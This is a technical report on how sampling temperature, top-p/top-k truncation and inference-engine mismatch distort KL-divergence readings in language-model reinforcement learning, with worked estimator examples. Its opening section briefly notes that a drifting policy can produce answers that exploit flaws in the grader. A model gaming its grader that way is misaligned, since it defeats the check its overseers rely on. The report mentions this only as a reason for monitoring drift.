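# How temperature, top-p and inference-engine mismatch distort KL readings in language model reinforcement learning

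## What a KL reading is and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model answers a set of prompts, a grader scores the answers, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model drifts away from the one that training started with. Some drift is intended, but too much can lead to garbled language, answers that exploit flaws in the grader, or lost abilities. Engineers therefore track the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They also use KL to check the training system itself, which usually generates text with one program and computes gradients with another. The two programs should assign each word the same probability, and KL measures how far they are from doing so.

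The "KL" in a training log is an average over sampled tokens. It equals the KL divergence only under certain conditions, which ordinary software settings can violate.

### Next-token distributions and their divergence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the prompt and everything written so far (the prefix), the model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The natural logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability. Software stores log-probabilities because summing them over the tokens of a response gives the log-probability of the whole response.

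Two of these next-token distributions matter most. The policy, π, is the model in training. The reference policy, ref, is a frozen model, usually a copy from the start of the run. For any two distributions p and q over the same vocabulary, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over all tokens v.

KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The order of the arguments matters because KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) weighted by p, the first distribution.

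If a vocabulary has four tokens, A to D, and the policy π gives them probabilities (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) while the reference policy gives them (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10), then KL(π‖ref) = 0.2433 − 0.0456 − 0.0693 − 0.0347 = 0.0937 nats. This is the value a log of drift should show. The reverse KL(ref‖π) is 0.1005 nats.

### The training loop and its three KLs

A training round begins when the inference engine, a program that generates text quickly, samples several responses to each prompt. Common engines are vLLM and SGLang. The trainer, for example FSDP or Megatron, then runs those responses through the model again, computes gradients and updates the weights, which the engine loads for the next round. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights, because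 they differ in low-level code, order of additions and numerical precision.

Three different quantities come out of this loop, and dashboards tend to label all of them "KL".

- KL to reference compares the policy with the frozen reference policy. It measures drift over the whole run.
- Sampler–trainer KL compares the inference engine's probabilities with the trainer's under the same weights. It measures disagreement between two programs, and with perfect software it would be zero.
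- Update KL compares the policy before and after the gradient steps on one batch. It measures how big a step the optimiser just took.

The documentation for Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation of the PPO algorithm, lists the first as `objective/kl` and the last as `policy/approxkl_avg`, and warns that they are not the same. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) defines the sampler–trainer KL as a separate diagnostic for verl, another training library.

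The last two quantities are easy to run together, since both concern the gap between the policy now and whatever produced the tokens. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split that gap exactly. Write μ for the sampler, the distribution from which the engine actually drew the token y, and π_old for the trainer's distribution at the weights the engine was using. Then

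log π(y) − log μ(y) = [log π(y) − log π_old(y)] + [log π_old(y) − log μ(y)].

The first bracket is the lag from weight updates, and the second is the numerical discrepancy between the programs. In their experiments, the discrepancy stayed roughly constant during training while the lag grew with the updates. Some pipelines save a pass through the model by using the engine's log-probabilities instead of computing π_old, a shortcut called bypass mode. The "update KL" in such a pipeline contains both brackets, and they can't be separated from the chart alone.

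### Three estimators: k1, k2 and k3

Computing the exact KL between two language models over whole responses is infeasible because there are too many possible responses. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes the usual alternative, which is to estimate it by sampling. At a single prefix, the exact sum over the vocabulary is feasible, but Zhang and Ba (2026) note in *EMA Policy Gradient* that its memory use grows with the size of the vocabulary, whereas a sampled estimate needs only the log-probabilities of the one token that the engine drew.

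The standard sampled estimates go back to a blog post. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three of them, now generally known as k1, k2 and k3. Let a be the distribution that the tokens should have come from, b the one to compare it with, and r = b(y)/a(y) the ratio of their probabilities for the sampled token y. Then

k1 = −log r = log a(y) − log b(y)

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

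If the tokens are sampled from a, the mean of k1 is KL(a‖b), so k1 is unbiased. But it is noisy, because individual values are often negative even though the divergence never is, and many of them cancel in the average. To reduce the noise, Schulman added r − 1 as a control variate, which is a term with zero mean that tends to move in the opposite direction to k1. Its mean under a is Σ a(v) · b(v)/a(v) − 1 = Σ b(v) − 1 = 0, provided a gives some probability to every token that b does. The result, k3, is therefore also unbiased, and it cannot be negative for any token because log r never exceeds r − 1.

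k2 cannot be negative either, but it is biased. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) writes out its mean: half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the KL. That is close to the KL when the two distributions are close, and not otherwise.

For the four-token example, with a = π and b = ref:

| Token | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.405 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
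| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.182 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Mean under the policy | | | 0.0937 | 0.0895 | 0.0937 |

The standard deviation of k1 here is 0.413, more than four times the true KL, and that of k3 is 0.092. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL takes about 1,900 independent tokens with k1 and about 100 with k3. Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2 had a bias of 0.2%. When the true KL was 0.5, the bias of k2 rose to 25%, while k3 remained unbiased and had a slightly lower standard deviation than k2.

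k1, k2 and k3 are all in current use. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025) call k1 and k3 the most common. OpenAI's InstructGPT used k1, which is the default in Hugging Face's trainer. Amos (*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, 2026) reports that DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced the GRPO algorithm, uses k3 and that Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 uses k2. Amos also cites Thinking Machines Lab's StableReinforce, which estimates the KL from sampler to trainer with k1 by default and offers k3 as an option.

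Many runs also use the estimate in training, as a penalty on drift. Hugging Face's trainer, for example, sums the per-token values over a response, multiplies by a coefficient (0.05 by default) and subtracts the product from the response's score, so an error in the estimate becomes an error in the reward. Penalties can also produce wrong gradients. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that differentiating an unbiased estimate of the KL does not in general give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. On average, differentiating k1 gives zero, and differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the KL with the two distributions swapped. An estimator that is suitable for charting the KL can therefore be unsuitable for a loss function, though charting is the easier use and its values can also be wrong.

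### Per token or per sequence

The KL between two models' distributions over whole responses is the expected sum of the next-token KLs along the response, as Tang and Munos explain. Some tools log that sum, and others log the mean per token, which is much smaller. If the four-token example were typical of every position, a 500-token response would have a KL of 0.0937 nats per token and about 47 nats per sequence. Log-ratios also add up across tokens. In an example from Li's verl notes, a log-ratio of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens gives a sequence-level ratio of about 2.7.

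Per-sequence KL also rises when responses get longer, even if the policy is no further from the reference at any position. Responses often get longer during reinforcement learning, so a rising per-sequence KL curve should be read alongside a plot of response length. Per-token KL avoids this problem but leaves a smaller ambiguity about how to average, because a mean over all tokens in the batch gives long responses more weight than a mean of per-response means. In the rest of this report, KL values are per token unless otherwise stated.

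### From logits to a drawn token

Every statement above about bias began with "if the tokens come from a". Whether they do depends on what the inference engine does between computing the logits and picking a token. The steps run in this order:

1. The model produces a logit for each token in the vocabulary. Penalties for repetition and lists of banned words, where the user has set any, change the logits at this point.
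2. The engine divides every logit by the temperature, T. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens more probable still, and a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution.
3. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable ones. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
4. The engine rescales the probabilities of the surviving tokens so that they sum to one again (renormalisation).
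5. It draws a token at random from the result.

The distribution at step 5 is the sampler, μ. With no penalties in force, and leaving rounding aside, it follows from the policy by a formula. If S is the set of surviving tokens,

μ(v) = π(v)^(1/T) / Σ π(u)^(1/T), summed over u in S, for v in S, and μ(v) = 0 for every other token.

At T = 1 with no tokens removed, this is π. Setting top-k to 3 at T = 1 removes token D from the running example. The policy gives the remaining tokens a total probability of 0.95, called the kept mass. Dividing by the kept mass turns 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10 into 0.632, 0.263 and 0.105.

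The documentation and source code of vLLM show this order, with top-k and top-p applied after temperature, so temperature affects which tokens top-p removes. They also show that, by default, vLLM computes the log-probabilities it returns with the text from the raw logits, before any penalty, temperature or truncation. These are therefore log-probabilities under the policy, not the distribution the token was sampled from. The `processed_logprobs` setting returns the values computed after those steps instead. According to a comment in the code, vLLM's previous sampler computed log-probabilities after penalties and temperature, so upgrading vLLM can change what a logged value means.

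Researchers who want to study numerical mismatch alone sample at temperature 1 without truncation. Li and colleagues did this so that only stale weights and engine numerics remained as sources of mismatch. Production settings often differ. For example, Hugging Face's trainer samples at temperature 0.7 by default.

### What the average estimates when the sampler is something else

Suppose the tokens come from μ, while the log-probabilities in the estimator come from a and b. The mean of k1 is then Σ μ(v) · log( a(v)/b(v) ). Multiplying and dividing by μ(v) inside the logarithm splits it in two, since log(a/b) = log(μ/b) − log(μ/a), and so

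mean k1 = KL(μ‖b) − KL(μ‖a).

k3 is k1 plus r − 1, with r = b/a, so its mean has one more piece:

mean k3 = KL(μ‖b) − KL(μ‖a) + E_μ[b/a] − 1,

where E_μ stands for the average over tokens drawn from μ. (Both lines assume that a and b give some probability to every token that μ can draw.)

If μ = a, then KL(μ‖a) is zero and E_μ[b/a] is one, by the same sum that made k3 unbiased earlier, so the means of k1 and k3 both equal KL(a‖b). For any other μ, neither mean has to equal KL(a‖b). The mean of k1 becomes KL(μ‖b) − KL(μ‖a), which is negative when the sampler is closer to b than to a. The mean of k3 stays non-negative because each of its terms is non-negative, so it can look plausible even when it is wrong. The documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* warns that on tokens from any source other than a, the result is still a non-negative divergence of some sort but no longer estimates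 the KL in either direction.

Even a small mismatch between the sampler and the policy can distort a KL reading. Suppose the sampler in the running example is (0.65, 0.22, 0.09, 0.04), the policy with five percentage points moved onto the top token. The two are very close, with KL(μ‖π) only 0.0055 nats. But KL(μ‖ref) is 0.1388, so the mean of k1 is 0.1388 − 0.0055 = 0.1333, which is 42% above the true 0.0937. The extra term in k3 is 0.9573 − 1 = −0.0427, which brings its mean to 0.0907, about 3% too low.

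The error is much larger than the mismatch that causes it because the two scale differently. For either estimator, the error is Σ (μ(v) − a(v)) · k(v), where k(v) is the estimator's value at token v. This error is proportional to the amount of probability that has moved, while KL(μ‖a), the KL between sampler and policy, is roughly proportional to the square of that amount. Halving the shift halves the error but reduces KL(μ‖a) to about a quarter. The KL to reference can therefore be inaccurate even when KL(μ‖a) is tiny. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the average converges to the wrong value.

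k3 does better here because its values over the four tokens span a narrower range than k1's, and because the errors partly cancel. That is not a general rule. Its ratio term grows without limit where the reference gives a token far more probability than the policy does, and a sampler that draws such tokens too often, or too rarely, can throw k3 off badly.

The identities apply to each of the three logged quantities, with different distributions in the roles of a and b:

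| Logged quantity | a | b | The tokens must come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL to reference | policy | reference policy | the policy |
| Sampler–trainer KL | engine's reported probabilities | trainer's probabilities, same weights | the distribution the engine reports |
| Update KL | policy before the gradient steps | policy after them | the policy before the steps |

In principle, the sampler–trainer KL can most easily satisfy μ = a, because an engine can report exactly the distribution it drew from. Li's proof that k3 measures this KL in verl relies on this equality when it takes the average trainer-to-engine ratio to be one. The equality fails with vLLM's default reporting and a temperature other than 1.

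The table also assumes that a and b are the distributions named in their columns. If a pipeline computes the policy's log-probabilities at one temperature and the reference's at another, or takes one set from the inference engine and the other from the trainer, the identities still hold, but for a different a or b from the one on the chart's label, even if sampling is perfect.

A KL reading still depends on the sampler even where it doesn't matter whether μ = a, for instance in a pipeline that computes the exact sum over the vocabulary at every position. The identities describe a single prefix, but a logged KL is an average over many prefixes, all written by the sampler. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* makes the corresponding point that reweighting a token by the ratio of trainer to engine probability corrects the token's distribution given its prefix,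 but not how often that prefix occurs. If the policy has changed most on prefixes the sampler rarely produces, the average will barely change. Li and colleagues saw this with a sampler that ran on old weights, when some of their runs collapsed without any sign of it in a KL measured on the sampler's own prefixes.

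## How sampling temperature changes the reading

Temperature is the simplest way for the sampler to differ from the policy. Here π_T is the sampler at temperature T with no truncation, and ref_T is the reference policy at the same temperature. The engine draws tokens from π_T, and the trainer then scores them by computing each token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference policy. The trainer can apply the temperature to both models, only one or neither, and the KL to reference depends on this choice.

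For the four-token example, where the true KL(π‖ref) is 0.094 nats, the average readings are:

| Sampling temperature T | Both scored at 1, k1 | Both scored at 1, k3 | Both scored at T | Policy at T, reference at 1 | Policy at T, reference an identical model at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.071 | 0.207 | 0.430 | 0.140 |
| 0.8 | 0.161 | 0.084 | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0 |
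| 2 | −0.083 | 0.127 | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.090 |

The last three columns need only one number each because k1 and k3 have the same mean there.

### Scoring both models at temperature 1

In this case, the log-probabilities are correctly computed under π and ref, but the tokens are sampled from π_T instead of π. By the identity for k1 in the previous section, the mean is KL(π_T‖ref) − KL(π_T‖π). At T = 0.5 that is 0.430 − 0.140 = 0.289, about three times the true value. The mean is too high because the sampler draws token A 83% of the time instead of 60%, and A is the only token with a higher probability under π than under ref, with a log-ratio of 0.405. At T = 2, the sampler draws A only 43% of the time and draws C or D 30% of the time instead of 15%. C and D each have a log-ratio of −0.693, and the mean falls to −0.083.

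A negative average over many tokens is recognizably wrong, but the reading of 0.289 could pass for a correct one. k3 errs in the opposite direction because its largest values are at C and D. It reads 24% too low at T = 0.5 and 35% too high at T = 2. Two dashboards that use different estimators could therefore show the KL moving in opposite directions when the sampler is cooled.

This convention gives a KL reading of exactly zero when the policy and the reference are identical, because every log-ratio is zero whichever tokens are sampled. The error appears only when the two models differ.

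### Scoring both models at the sampling temperature

If the trainer also divides both models' logits by T, the tokens come from the distribution being scored. Both estimators are then unbiased for KL(π_T‖ref_T), the KL divergence between the tempered distributions, rather than for KL(π‖ref). This divergence is 0.207 nats at T = 0.5 and 0.027 nats at T = 2. It is the natural choice if users will sample from the model at temperature T.

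OpenAI's 2019 code for reinforcement learning from human feedback divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities, according to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), an attempt to reproduce that code. When the reproducers left out the division in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse. The example would suggest a faster rise for a temperature below 1, where k1 is 0.289 without the division and 0.207 with it. But the KL was also a penalty in the reward, so the test can't separate a wrong reading from a real change in how the policy trained.

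### Tempering only one side

If the trainer scores the policy at T and the reference at 1, the average is KL(π_T‖ref). This is again a true KL, but it mixes the effect of training with the effect of temperature. At T = 0.5, the reading is 0.140 nats even for two identical models, which is more than the whole drift in the running example. The temperature setting can also hide drift. In the example, the reference is flatter than the policy, so flattening the policy with T = 2 happens to bring it close to the reference, and the reading is only 0.006 nats.

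Applying the temperature only to the reference reverses the sign of the k1 reading for identical models, which becomes −0.140 at T = 0.5. A temperature mismatch also distorts sampler–trainer KL when the engine reports log-probabilities at one temperature and the trainer computes them at another. The chart then shows a difference even if the two would match at the same temperature.

*Before and After Temperature* (Parupudi, Ponnada et al., 2026) compares the tempered and untempered distributions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 creative-writing prompts. It takes the smallest set of most probable tokens that holds 90% of the untempered probability, then measures how much of the tempered probability falls on the same set. The result was 1.000 at T = 0.3, 0.982 at T = 0.8 and 0.868 at T = 1.5. The figure for T = 1.5 probably understates the change, because it covers only the 200 most probable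 tokens recorded at each position, and 88% of the tokens the model drew were outside those 200. At T = 0.8, with 100 tokens recorded per position, 0.09% of the drawn tokens were outside the recorded set.

Some researchers deliberately temper only one of the two distributions in the KL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of distillation (training a student model to imitate a teacher), computes its KL objective with the teacher at temperature 0.5 and the student at 1. This sharpens the teacher distribution that the student is trained to match, so a student that copied the untempered teacher exactly would still have a positive KL.

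### The small-difference approximation

When the policy and the reference are close, a short formula shows how the reading depends on T. Let d(v) = log π(v) − log ref(v). This is the difference between the two models' logits for token v, up to a constant that the softmax removes. Tempering both sides divides the difference by T:

log π_T(v) − log ref_T(v) = d(v)/T − c,

where c is the same for every token. Since the probabilities in ref_T must sum to one, c = −log E[e^(−d/T)], with the average taken under π_T. Averaging the log-ratio under π_T then gives the exact KL:

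KL(π_T‖ref_T) = E[d]/T + log E[e^(−d/T)].

For small d/T, the second term expands to −E[d]/T + Var(d)/(2T²), plus terms of third order and higher. The two terms in E[d] cancel, leaving

KL(π_T‖ref_T) ≈ Var(d)/(2T²), with the variance taken under π_T.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, uses the T = 1 case, in which the KL is half the variance of the change in the logits. This quadratic relationship held below about 0.25 nats in tests that compared models with copies whose weights had random noise added. Because random noise produced the changes in these tests, the limit is only a rough guide for policies changed by reinforcement learning.

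The approximation gets worse as the temperature falls. In the running example, it gives 0.0269 at T = 2 (the exact value is 0.0271), 0.085 at T = 1 (exact 0.094) and 0.142 at T = 0.5 (exact 0.207). Dividing by a smaller T makes the logit differences larger, and the neglected terms then grow faster than the one the formula keeps.

Multiplying a logged KL by T² does not give the KL at temperature 1, because the variance is weighted by π_T and so also depends on T. In the example, the variance is 0.071 at T = 0.5, 0.170 at T = 1 and 0.215 at T = 2. Multiplying by T² would turn the reading of 0.207 at T = 0.5 into 0.052 and the reading of 0.027 at T = 2 into 0.108, but the KL at temperature 1 is 0.094. Lowering the temperature also does not always raise the reading, which is 0.221 at T = 0.25 but 0.055 at T = 0.1. At T = 0.1, both tempered distributions put nearly all their probability on token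 A. If the two models had different top tokens, the reading would instead grow without limit as T approached 0.

The same algebra gives the size of the spurious reading for identical models with one side tempered. The logit difference is then (1/T − 1) log π, so

KL(π_T‖π) ≈ ½ (1/T − 1)² Var(log π).

The gap is small near T = 1 and grows quickly as T moves away from 1. It is also close to zero wherever the policy is nearly certain of the next token, so it will change over a run as the policy becomes more or less certain. Subtracting the value measured at the first step therefore won't remove it.

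### Comparing curves made at different temperatures

KL-to-reference curves from runs with different sampling temperatures are not comparable, even if the runs use the same estimator and scoring convention. If the policy and reference are both scored at the sampling temperature T, each run measures the KL between a different pair of distributions. If both are scored at temperature 1, the log-ratios are correct but are averaged over tokens sampled at T, which introduces an error that depends on T.

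An exact sum over the vocabulary at every position, with both models at temperature 1, would remove these errors but not the effect of temperature on the sampled text. *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (Pan, 2026) provides some evidence of how large that effect can be. Pan trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on text sampled at temperature 1 or 0.8, and always scored the policy at 1. Over the first five steps, the 7B policy's entropy (a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token) averaged 0.63 nats on text sampled at 1 and 0.27 to 0.28 on text sampled at 0.8. Five small updates can hardly explain this difference, since all these runs started from the same weights. Cooler sampling seems to have produced prefixes after which the next token was easier to predict. A KL averaged over those prefixes is likely to shift too, because two models have little room to differ where both are nearly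 certain.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* also separates generation temperature from scoring temperature, swapping the temperatures used to generate text while leaving the scoring temperatures unchanged. Accuracy changed little with the forward KL (from teacher to student) as the objective, but the reverse KL was more sensitive to where the text came from.

Temperature can also change within a run. In *Let it Calm*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) start each response at a temperature of 1.2 and lower it as the response gets longer, to a floor of 0.1 for their smaller models. They slow the decline as training proceeds, so by their formula the temperature reaches the floor after about 19 tokens at the start of training and about 390 tokens at step 100. The KL at step 100 therefore averages over a different mix of temperatures from the KL at step 1. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026),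 on reinforcement learning for coding models, recommends an initial stage at low temperature followed by stages at higher ones. If a trainer scores both models at the sampling temperature, each switch makes the measured KL jump. In the running example, going from 0.8 to 1 would lower the reading from 0.129 to 0.094 with no change in the weights.

To make a curve interpretable, a report of a run needs to state:

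- the sampling temperature, including any schedule, and any truncation
- the temperature at which the trainer scored the policy, and the one at which it scored the reference
- the estimator, and whether the average is per token or per sequence.

These details explain why two KL curves differ, but they are not enough to convert one into the other. The most direct way to compare the runs is to sample fresh responses from saved copies of each policy at temperature 1 without truncation, then score them under both the policy and its reference model at temperature 1. This takes some extra generation, but not at every step.

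### Training on text sampled at other temperatures

The same mismatch affects training. Reinforcement learning is on-policy when the training text comes from the policy being optimised, and off-policy when it comes from another distribution. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, point out that sampling at any T other than 1 makes the text off-policy for a model scored at 1. Their method trains a model on its own correct, short answers and does not correct for the sampler. On a 1.5B-parameter model, temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6 shortened the answers too much and lowered accuracy, sometimes to the point of collapse. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss kept rising. Training was stable only at T = 1, and they attribute the failures at the other temperatures to off-policy text.

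The off-policy explanation is plausible, but temperature also changes how varied the samples are, and that alone could account for the following two results. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares T = 1.0 with T = 0.6 and attributes the worse result at 0.6 to a lack of variety. At 0.6, entropy was either extremely low from the start or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and learning stagnated. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* reports that training fails when a low temperature makes the initial outputs too uniform.

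Whether the text is off-policy also depends on the temperature at which the trainer scores it. If the trainer scores at T, it is training π_T, so text sampled from π_T is on-policy. If it scores at 1, the text is off-policy unless T = 1, and the trainer can correct for this by multiplying each token's contribution by an importance weight, π(y)/π_T(y). Yang and colleagues show that the mean square of these weights, which determines how much noise they add, is smallest at T = 1. In the running example it is 1 at T = 1, 1.03 at T = 0.8, 1.15 at T = 2 and 1.74 at T = 0.5.

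Pan tested whether lowering the sampling temperature could still help when the sampler uses old policy weights. The trainer updated the policy at every step, but the engine loaded new weights only every N steps. Each step used 16 prompts with 8 responses each, and token-level importance weights were capped at 2. In the main comparison, the sampler ran at temperature 1 or 0.8, while the policy, the reference and the KL penalty stayed at 1. Pan set vLLM to return the tempered probabilities because its default setting would have made every importance weight wrong.

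With N = 192 on the GSM8K benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, the 1.5B model sampled at temperature 1 reached about 0.81 accuracy, then collapsed between steps 185 and 190 in all three runs, which ended at 0.61, 0.59 and 0.47. The three matching runs sampled at 0.8 ended between 0.848 and 0.859. On the two random seeds that Pan compared directly, cooled runs with N = 192 finished at the same average accuracy, 0.857, as uncooled runs with N = 96. For the 7B model, Pan predicted from earlier runs that N = 144 would be too long without cooling but workable with it. Two pairs of runs matched this prediction. The uncooled runs degraded before their first refresh and ended at 0.68 and 0.81, while the cooled runs ended at 0.92 and 0.93, although one of them dipped temporarily in its second cycle.

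Cooling did not always help. With N = 288, no temperature kept the 1.5B model stable throughout, and at N = 96 cooling made no difference to final accuracy. Without importance weights, all three cooled runs collapsed even at N = 96. All the runs used one model family and mathematical tasks, so they don't establish that 0.8 is a good temperature in general. The result doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, because they used no importance weights and did not let the sampler fall far behind.

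Pan's KL readings are harder to interpret than the accuracies. At step 110, the KL between sampler and policy for the 1.5B model was 0.12 to 0.13 nats without cooling and 0.05 to 0.06 with it. If Pan computed this from the recorded sampler probabilities, the cooled reading compares a tempered sampler with an untempered policy and would be above zero even with identical weights. This may also help explain why colder samplers did not lower the KL further. It was 0.055 at T = 0.8, 0.060 at 0.7 and 0.083 at 0.6. By the approximation above, the KL from tempering alone is about seven times as large at 0.6 as at 0.8 if the variance stays the same.

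Pan also reports that the policy's KL to its initial weights at step 90 was two to eight times smaller in the cooled runs, at equal or higher accuracy, and concludes that they made the same progress with less movement. Assuming this KL is averaged over the training samples, as KL penalties usually are, the values for the two groups of runs come from different text. In the running example, sampling at 0.8 lowers k3 by only about a tenth, so the change of tokens alone looks too small to explain a factor of two or more. Easier prefixes could have a larger effect, as the entropy figures suggest. Scoring both sets of policies on fresh text sampled at temperature 1 would show how much of the difference is in the policies themselves.

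## How top-p and top-k truncation change the reading

Top-p and top-k truncation give some tokens a probability of zero, whereas temperature changes how often the engine draws each token but leaves every token possible. With truncation, the trainer averages log-ratios over a sample that can never contain the excluded tokens, however large the batch.

### What each rule keeps

Min-p is a newer rule that, like top-k and top-p, keeps a set of likely tokens at each position. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines this set as every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

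In the running example, the policy gives tokens A to D probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Top-k 2 keeps A and B. Min-p 0.2 keeps the same two tokens, because its threshold is 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12. Top-p 0.9 keeps A, B and C, since A and B together reach only 0.85.

The rules behave differently when the policy is unsure of the next token. Top-k keeps the same number of tokens whether they hold 99% of the probability or 10%. Top-p adds tokens until their total probability reaches p, so it keeps more of them as the distribution flattens. Min-p also keeps more, but it doesn't guarantee any particular total probability.

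If Z is the kept mass, the sampler at temperature 1 is μ(v) = π(v)/Z for each surviving token and zero for the rest.

### Scoring both models over the full vocabulary

Suppose the engine truncates, but the trainer scores the sampled tokens under the full policy and reference distributions. Each log-ratio is then correct, but the average leaves out the discarded tokens and gives the remaining ones too much weight. With top-k 2, the sampler draws A 70.6% of the time and B 29.4%. The mean of k1 is 0.706 × 0.405 − 0.294 × 0.182 = 0.233 nats, about two and a half times the true KL of 0.094. The mean of k3 is 0.056, 40% too low.

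Swapping the two models changes the sign of k1. If the policy is (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and the reference is (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05), the true KL is 0.100 nats, but with top-k 2 the mean of k1 is −0.154 and the mean of k3 is 0.061.

| Top-k | Kept mass | k1 | k3 | Kept mass, models exchanged | k1, exchanged | k3, exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (all tokens) | 1 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
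| 3 | 0.95 | 0.135 | 0.083 | 0.90 | 0.035 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.70 | −0.154 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.072 | 0.40 | −0.405 | 0.095 |

A short derivation shows when k1 turns negative. Let Z_ref be the total probability that the reference gives to the surviving tokens, and let ref_S be the reference rescaled over those tokens so that it sums to one. For a surviving token, π(v) = Z · μ(v) and ref(v) = Z_ref · ref_S(v). Substituting these into the log-ratio and averaging over μ gives

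mean k1 = KL(μ‖ref_S) + log(Z/Z_ref).

The first term measures how differently the two models weight the surviving tokens relative to each other, and it can't be negative. The second compares the total probability each model gives those tokens, and is negative when the policy gives them less than the reference does. In the original example, the terms sum to 0.0384 + 0.1942 = 0.2326. Swapping the models gives 0.0406 − 0.1942 = −0.1536. So k1 tends to read too low, or even below zero, when training has flattened the policy, and too high when training has sharpened it.

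For k3, the average of ref/π over the sampled tokens is Z_ref/Z instead of one, so

mean k3 = KL(μ‖ref_S) + [Z_ref/Z − 1 − log(Z_ref/Z)].

The bracket is never negative and is small when Z and Z_ref are close, so k3 looks plausible in every row of the table. An engineer who saw −0.154 would look for a bug, but 0.061 looks like ordinary drift. Logging both estimators helps because their means should agree on correctly sampled tokens.

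Neither estimator can detect a change confined to the discarded tokens. If the reference were (0.60, 0.25, 0.05, 0.10), which is the policy with the probabilities of C and D swapped, the true KL would be 0.035 nats, but with top-k 2 both estimators would give exactly zero. Importance weights don't help because the discarded tokens are never sampled.

A negative reading doesn't prove truncation, because a plain sampled estimate can fall below zero from noise alone, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes. But in the exchanged example, the standard error of k1 over 10,000 independent tokens is about 0.003 nats, so noise can't explain a reading of −0.154.

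### Renormalising only the policy

When both models are scored over the full vocabulary, an identical policy and reference still give a KL reading of zero, as they did with temperature. This is no longer guaranteed if only one model's log-probabilities have been renormalised, for instance when a pipeline takes the policy's log-probabilities from vLLM with the `processed_logprobs` setting and computes the reference's in the trainer.

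Renormalising divides each surviving probability by Z, so log μ(v) = log π(v) − log Z. Since Z is below one, the policy's log-probability rises by −log Z at every token, and so does k1:

log μ(v) − log ref(v) = [log π(v) − log ref(v)] − log Z.

When the two models are identical, the bracketed term is zero and the reading is −log Z. With top-k 2 in the running example, that is −log 0.85 = 0.163 nats, which is more than the drift the chart is supposed to measure. With the drift included, the k1 reading is 0.233 + 0.163 = 0.395 nats. If the pipeline renormalises the reference over the surviving tokens but not the policy, the reading for identical models is −0.163 nats instead.

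Top-p limits this offset. The surviving tokens hold at least p of the probability, so −log Z can't exceed −log p:

| Top-p | Largest offset per token (nats) | Largest offset over 1,000 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 105 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 357 |

If top-p 0.95 kept exactly 0.95 of the mass at each of 1,000 positions, a policy sampling freely would draw every token from the surviving sets with probability 0.95^1000, or about 5 in 10^23, while a truncated sampler always does so. The 51 nats are the negative natural log of that probability.

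The offset is usually below the cap because the last token that top-p keeps normally takes the total probability past p, and because Z is close to one where the policy is almost certain of the next token. In the running example, top-p 0.9 keeps a mass of 0.95, so the offset is 0.051 rather than the cap of 0.105. The offset also changes during a run as the policy becomes more or less certain.

The cap depends on a few conditions:

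- No other rule removes tokens. Adding top-k can reduce the kept mass below p.
- The temperature is not below 1. Otherwise p is a share of the tempered distribution, not of the policy's. At T = 0.5, top-p 0.95 keeps only A and B in the example, which hold 97% of the tempered probability but 85% of the policy's.
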